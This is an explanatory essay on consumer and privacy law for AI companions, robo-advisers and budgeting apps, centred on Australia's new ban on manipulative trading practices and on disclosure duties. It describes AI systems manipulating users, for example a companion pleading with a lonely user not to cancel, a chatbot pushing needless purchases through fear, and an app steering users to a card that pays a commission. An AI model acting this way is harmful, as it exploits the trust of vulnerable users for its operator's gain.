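Suppose a lonely user confides in an AI companion every night for a year and then buys an expensive subscription on its recommendation. The user trusts the companion, but a court cannot hold it responsible because it is not a legal person. The company that receives the money is a legal person, but its staff may never have heard of this user. To hold the company responsible, a court would have to combine the companion's influence with the company's benefit, which it could conceivably do. As Gal recounts, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was a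 separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, although that dispute concerned wrong information about a refund and not a relationship of trust.

In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, Marks describes a proposal by Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin that avoids the question of intent by treating AI systems as "risky agents without intentions". Courts would judge these systems by objective standards, including fiduciary duties such as loyalty when an AI performs a fiduciary's role. Proving a breach of loyalty, unlike proving undue influence, would not require showing that the AI had overcome the user's will.

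It is also unclear where ordinary persuasion ends. Contract law lets sellers use presentation and sales skill, but Tjong Tjin Tai, in *Contract Law and Persuasive Design*, finds hardly any theoretical discussion of why it does so or where the limits lie. Figueroa (2026), in *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, would set one limit in advance by separating commercial from non-commercial conversations and banning undisclosed promotion in exchanges that imitate a relationship. Such a rule could apply to many transactions at once, whereas the doctrine of undue influence usually undoes one transaction for one person. The doctrine could therefore help with a large gift or investment, but hardly with everyday purchases such as groceries.

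### Manipulation that need not mislead

Kayleen Manwaring, a consumer law scholar at the University of New South Wales, identified the same gap in consumer legislation. Adams, in the technology column *Neural Notes*, gives the example of a chatbot that uses "doom and gloom" to push vulnerable people into buying things they do not need, without saying anything strictly misleading. Manwaring thought the law did not deal with this adequately, given how courts had decided cases on unconscionable conduct, the especially harsh behaviour that the ACL prohibits.

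On 2 July 2026, Parliament passed the ban on unfair trading practices that the government had announced in 2024, and it will apply from 1 July 2027, according to the Australian Treasury's *Unfair trading tricks and traps to be banned* (2026). According to *Australian Consumer Law update* (Lane, Rajagopalan and Lee, 2026), the new section 28B of the ACL has two requirements. The conduct must manipulate a consumer or unreasonably distort the environment in which the consumer decides, or be likely to do either. It must also cause detriment or be likely to.

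The statute does not define manipulation, but the government's explanatory memorandum describes it as wrongful interference, not necessarily dishonest, that changes a consumer's behaviour against the consumer's interests. The Parliamentary Library's *Competition and Consumer Amendment (Unfair Trading Practices) Bill 2026* (2026) explains that detriment can include wasted time, frustration or diminished choice. *Australia's new unfair trading practices regime*, by Thompson, Hick and colleagues (2026), gives the maximum penalty for a company as A$100 million, three times the benefit or 30% of turnover, whichever is greatest.

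A warm voice or a human name would probably not breach section 28B, because the memorandum excludes legitimate and generally accepted marketing. An AI companion that pleaded with a lonely user not to cancel a subscription would be much closer to a breach. This would resemble "confirm shaming", where a website makes customers feel guilty for declining an offer. Thompson and colleagues list confirm shaming among the practices the ban may catch. Calls like those from "Daniel" might also breach the section if they continued after the ban began. Failure to disclose material information is one of the statute's examples, and several minutes on the phone with a machine could count as wasted time.

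The book experiment shows why detriment could still be difficult to prove. Participants could exchange their book for US$1, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as everyone else. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people in the persuasion groups who kept their book fell by only about five percentage points. A company could argue that most buyers were content, though a regulator could reply that the chatbot had narrowed their choice without their knowledge.

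Business groups objected to this breadth. According to the Parliamentary Library, the Australian Industry Group thought it unclear what would count as manipulation and wanted the ban limited to material financial detriment. The government instead dropped its draft's requirement that manipulation be unreasonable. Consumer groups thought the draft too narrow because it focused too much on the sales process and did not plainly state that businesses must not act unfairly.

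The ban does not yet cover financial services (Mallesons, *New ACL obligations*, 2026), so it does not apply to robo-advisers or insurance chatbots. The government has consulted on extending it to them.

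## What should firms disclose and explain, and to whom?

In their 2023 chapter on automated financial advice, Paterson and colleagues propose that firms tell people more about their tools, review how the tools perform and offer a way to challenge bad results. They draw these duties from principles of ethical AI, which governments and professional bodies have published in many versions. They apply these duties to robo-advisers and budgeting apps, but little in them is specific to finance.

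### Three layers of transparency

The most basic form of transparency is telling consumers that they are dealing with AI. This adds little for a robo-adviser or budgeting app, since people who choose one usually know the advice is automated. Paterson and colleagues therefore want firms to disclose the kind of technology as well, in particular whether the tool learns from data or follows rules written by people. Firms should also state the limits of the service, including how personal or expert the advice is. If a robo-adviser sorts clients into five groups and gives everyone in a group the same portfolio, the firm should disclose this, because clients may expect advice unique to them.

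*Why New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act Is Not Enough* (2025) describes a law that New York passed in May 2025. Businesses that use consumers' data to set prices by algorithm must print a notice beside each price: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA." The notice tells shoppers that an algorithm used their data, but not which data mattered or whether the price went up or down.

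Most consumers would probably learn little from being told what kind of technology a firm uses, since they may not know what an expert system is. But a regulator or journalist could use the information to check whether a slogan such as "trading with AI" accurately describes the software.

### Ways to explain a recommendation

Paterson and colleagues use "explanation" to mean telling someone why a system produced a particular recommendation, not publishing its code. One option they mention is a counterfactual, which describes what would have changed the result. A robo-adviser might tell a client, "We would have suggested the growth portfolio if you had planned to invest for ten years instead of three." Firms could also provide scores or weights that show how much each factor mattered, or use a simpler model that people can follow, at least where high accuracy is less important.

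Grochowski, Jabłonowska and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Transparency and Explainability for EU Consumer Protection*, note that the systems that perform best are often the hardest to explain. They distinguish this technical opacity from "relational" opacity, which depends on who has access to the system. The simple tools in the 2023 chapter were opaque mainly in the relational sense, and their owners could have explained them without losing any accuracy. A chatbot built on a large language model is opaque in both senses.

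Disclosing factors and weights may not be enough either. Yoo (2024) argues in *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI* that a meaningful transparency regime must also cover the data used to train the algorithm. A budgeting model trained only on data from people with steady salaries might give poor advice to a casual worker, even if its list of factors looked sensible.

### Review and challenge

Regulators expect robo-advice firms to have a human reviewer, but Paterson and colleagues see little value in this if the tool's design prevents that person from questioning or controlling it. An employee who approves 500 portfolios a day without seeing how the software chose them is unlikely to catch many errors. Accountability would instead require the firm to systematically examine the tool's training data, continuing use and outputs. They suggest modelling this on the audits that experts increasingly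 recommend for public sector AI.

Contestability is less developed. Lyons and Miller, who co-wrote the chapter, had observed in earlier work that little was known about what contesting an algorithmic decision involves. A person who loses a government benefit can challenge a decision about an entitlement, but a robo-adviser's client would have to argue that the advice was poor, did not match the firm's promises or broke the law. The expert who reviews the complaint may understand investing but not the software.

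Paterson and colleagues suggest that challenges could go through ombudsmen and regulators, who can look for systemic errors without reopening every piece of advice. This is sensible, but an ombudsman who waits for complaints will miss errors that nobody notices. Contestability therefore depends on the firm's own reviews and on someone outside the firm seeing the results.

### An invented example

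The following example and all its figures are invented. A budgeting app puts each user in one of six spending groups and recommends a credit card to each group. It considers 12 cards, all from banks that pay it commissions. Its staff have written rules that give each card up to 60 points for low cost, 20 for suiting the group's spending and 20 for the commission. The two leading cards for one group score as follows:

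| | Card A | Card B |
|---|---|---|
| Low cost | 42 | 54 |
| Suits the group's spending | 15 | 15 |
| Commission | 20 | 4 |
| Total | 77 | 73 |
| Total without commission | 57 | 69 |
| Estimated yearly cost to the user | A$210 | A$140 |

The app recommends Card A. Under the duties in the chapter, it might give the user this notice:

> Software chose this card. It follows rules that our staff wrote and does not learn from your spending. We compared 12 cards from banks that pay us, not the whole market. Everyone in your spending group sees the same card. We earn A$150 if you take it. If we ignored commissions, we would suggest Card B, which would cost someone in your group about A$70 less a year. You can ask us to review this suggestion or complain to the ombudsman.

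The firm would give the regulator much more, including the complete scoring rules with the date of every change, its commission agreements, and a record of which card it showed to each group. It would also supply its own reviews of the tool, including checks on how it classifies spending. Paterson and colleagues warn that a budgeting tool might classify menstrual products as discretionary instead of essential.

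From these records the regulator could calculate how often commissions changed the winning card. Suppose they did so for 34,200 users, and one in ten of those users took the more expensive card and paid A$70 more. Together they would lose about A$239,000 a year, a total that no user could work out from a single notice.

A true explanation can also mislead. The app could accurately tell users that commission accounts for only 20% of the available points, and many would conclude that it hardly mattered, even though it decided the result. The counterfactual about commissions is more informative. But if firms could choose the counterfactual, one might say, just as truthfully, that it would have suggested another card to someone who travelled more. A disclosure rule would therefore need to specify which facts the explanation must cover. Few firms would volunteer the notice above, and some might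 remove commissions from the ranking rather than publish it, which would help even users who never read notices.

### Do disclosures help anyone?

Many lawyers have lost faith in disclosure as a way to protect consumers, particularly in financial services and credit. Behavioural research suggests that people rely on rules of thumb and do not make better decisions merely because they have more information. Paterson and colleagues raise this objection, but reply that regulators do much to protect consumers and can use information that consumers cannot. Firms should therefore adjust the detail of an explanation to suit its recipient.

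The two 2026 experiments on persuasive chatbots partly support the objection. Labels did little to change which e-books people chose or what they thought of a policy, but people who saw a chatbot's instructions were much harder to persuade. Telling people specifically what a tool is instructed to do may therefore work better than a general label. Neither experiment tested a counterfactual or advice about money, and a sponsored novel is not necessarily a bad choice, so the experiments are at best indirect evidence on whether an explanation would help someone reject a bad credit card.

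The Trivago case supports the regulatory half of the reply, since the ACCC won with the help of detailed information about the company's algorithm. A less encouraging example comes from the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the national regulator for privacy and freedom of information. Its *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026) describes an October 2025 review of 23 government agencies that had statutory authority to automate decisions. Only 17% disclosed in the information they must publish about their operations that they automated decisions. The OAIC used outside sources to identify another 9% as likely users of automation, and could not tell whether the remaining 74% used it.

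A regulator who reads only public statements may therefore be unable to tell an organisation with nothing to disclose from one that has kept quiet. Paterson's reply works much better if regulators can demand internal records. Grochowski and colleagues distinguish "exoteric" transparency, which gives lay people adequate information, from "esoteric" transparency, which makes a system understandable to experts. They argue that EU law focuses on the first, while Paterson's reply relies heavily on the second. They doubt that transparency alone is an adequate remedy, but think it can help when consumers have collective powers to investigate and seek redress.

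Hartzog, Richards and colleagues go further in *Against AI Half Measures*, arguing that transparency alone does not produce accountability and that lawmakers must set substantive limits. In the invented example, a lawmaker could forbid the app from letting commissions affect its ranking. The ban would protect people who ignore the notice, and a regulator could check compliance by reading the scoring rules. But it might also cost a free app much of its revenue, which is a reason to compare it with disclosure first.

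### Are ethical principles too vague to bind a firm?

Critics complain that AI ethics principles are too general to be useful. A firm told to "be transparent" still does not know whether it must reveal a commission, and a court cannot penalise it merely for ignoring the instruction. Hartzog and colleagues consider the principles important but "a poor substitute for laws".

Paterson and colleagues accept that the principles are not legally binding and need legal rules to supplement them. They think the principles can still be effective once someone works out what they require in a particular setting and connects them to existing law. For example, regulators could interpret advisers' existing duties to give suitable advice and act in their clients' best interests as requiring clear disclosure about automation. A robo-adviser that concealed its use of broad client categories could then be in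 breach of those duties.

This is a good answer for robo-advisers, although their binding duty comes from the statute, which the principle only helps to interpret. It is less convincing for budgeting apps, which typically fall under general consumer law. Paterson and colleagues note that this law also requires reasonable care and skill in providing services, but an app that never claimed to be neutral might comply while disclosing very little about its commissions.

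### Bans, warnings and duties of care

Paterson has never relied on disclosure alone. *The Hidden Harms of Targeted Advertising by Algorithms* (Paterson, Chang and colleagues, 2021) examined advertisements that firms select using predictions about individual consumers. These advertisements may manipulate people's decisions and narrow the range of products they see. Many countries had responded with privacy and data rights based on consent, which Paterson and her colleagues thought were important but unlikely to be adequate.

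The 2023 chapter helps explain why consent is a weak safeguard. People give a budgeting app their data because they want its advice, so the firm can easily satisfy notice and consent requirements. Users may agree willingly and still know little about the quality of the advice they get.

The 2021 paper therefore recommends bans and warnings for some kinds of targeted advertising, alongside the existing prohibitions on misleading and unconscionable or unfair conduct. Whether to ban or warn should presumably depend on the harm. A warning might help someone decide against a risky offer, but it would not help someone who never sees a better offer because an algorithm has filtered it out.

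Paterson (2023) considered how to interpret, for robo-advisers, the duty of reasonable care that professional advisers already owe under the general law. She preferred this open-ended duty to a detailed technical code. Professional Planner's *Law reform will struggle to keep place with robo-advice development* reported her argument that law reform is slow and that rules aimed at a new technology may be out of date almost as soon as a legislature enacts them. A duty of care would require firms to address foreseeable risks in advance, such as biased data or an algorithm that does not suit the client.

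A duty of care would still apply if a firm replaced its handwritten rules with a language model, a change that Paterson expected in 2023. But a firm may not learn exactly what reasonable care requires until a court or regulator has considered a similar case. A client who sues would also need evidence of what the firm knew and tested, so the firm would still need to disclose its records to somebody.

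### Does AI need rules of its own?

Dickinson traces the law of deception back to English disputes over undelivered wool and spoiled wine in the fifteenth century. He thinks its basic principles have survived every change in technology since. He does not reject all new rules, but he stresses their drawbacks. He cites evidence suggesting that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation reduced data collection and tracking, but also made products harder for consumers to find, discouraged new apps and increased market concentration.

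General laws that don't mention AI can also require disclosure. Dickinson gives the example of American advertising guidelines that require social media influencers to reveal their commercial connections to brands. A similar rule would require the invented app to reveal its commission, whether software or a person had chosen the card.

Recent cases support the view that general law can assign responsibility for automated systems. Astris Law's *When Your AI Agent Gets It Wrong, Who Carries the Can?* (2026) cites the Trivago and Air Canada decisions, which held each company responsible for its system. It also cites *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore case about algorithms that traded at a price that differed from the market price by a factor of 250. To decide whether a mistake could undo the trades, the court looked at what the programmer knew when writing the software. All these systems followed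 rules or scripts, so the law firm considers the law on more autonomous AI agents untested.

The two views overlap, since Paterson also relies on general prohibitions and prefers a technology-neutral duty of care. But she argues for additional duties because a rule about who is liable does not reveal that a commission changed a recommendation. Requiring businesses to keep records of how they rank products could partly solve this problem, and lawmakers could apply the same requirement to a comparison site run entirely by human editors.

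### Disclosure duties in late 2026

From 10 December 2026, Australia's Privacy Act will require some disclosure about automated decisions. The rule applies when an organisation has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something substantially and directly related to making one. It covers only programs that use personal information about an individual, and only decisions that could reasonably be expected to affect that person's rights or interests significantly. The organisation's privacy policy must list the kinds of personal information the program uses, the kinds of decisions it makes alone, and the kinds to which it contributes substantially.

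The OAIC announced its guidance on 30 September in *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026). According to HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*, the rule can cover ordinary spreadsheets as well as AI, and can apply even when a person makes the final decision. Organisations generally do not have to disclose source code or exactly how an algorithm works.

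This is far less than Paterson and colleagues propose. As the OAIC acknowledges, the rule does not require organisations to notify the people affected, and gives them no right to request information or contest a decision. It also excludes commercially confidential information, which could easily include the scoring rules in the invented example. Western Australia's privacy statute is stricter. Since 1 July 2026 it has required the bodies it regulates to notify people about significant automated decisions, explain the automation on request and let them ask for human intervention.

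The federal rule may not cover many decision-support tools. It would probably cover a bank that uses software to approve credit card applications. But when a budgeting app suggests a card, the user decides whether to apply, and it is unclear whether the suggestion counts as a decision by the app's owner. In its May consultation, the OAIC raised a similar question about a job site that does not show a woman an engineering advertisement. It also asked whether charging one customer A$100 for a book that another bought for A$35 would be significant enough to fall under the rule.

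Whether the rule covers targeted advertising is equally uncertain. The OAIC cited European guidelines under which repeatedly showing advertisements for high-interest loans to someone in financial difficulty could have a significant effect. The marketing industry body ADMA, in *What the new ADM privacy rules mean for digital advertising*, emphasises that automation alone does not trigger the rule unless all its other conditions are met. Small firms may be exempt, since the Privacy Act mainly covers organisations with an annual turnover above A$3 million.

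The OAIC has become more willing to enforce transparency. MinterEllison's *OAIC ramps up privacy enforcement* describes a 2026 review of privacy policies, with penalties of up to A$66,000 for organisations that fail to meet the Act's transparency requirements. On 3 December 2026 the OAIC announced its first infringement and compliance notices under new powers (OAIC 2026). These measures may improve privacy policies, but they cannot make firms include facts that the Act does not require.

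Australia's AI Ethics Principles and Voluntary AI Safety Standard do not add binding duties. The industry body DECA (2026) asked the OAIC to align its privacy guidance with both, which would be one way to give them some practical influence. In July, Carolino (2026) reported that Australia had named consumer protection and a digital duty of care as AI safety priorities.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which the Act scheduled to apply from 2 August 2026, does create binding duties. One requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is already obvious. This duty corresponds to Paterson's first layer and would add little for someone who deliberately opened a robo-adviser. Article 86 is closer to her idea of explanation, but it concerns high-risk systems whose decisions have legal or similarly significant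 effects, so it probably would not cover a budgeting app's credit card suggestion.
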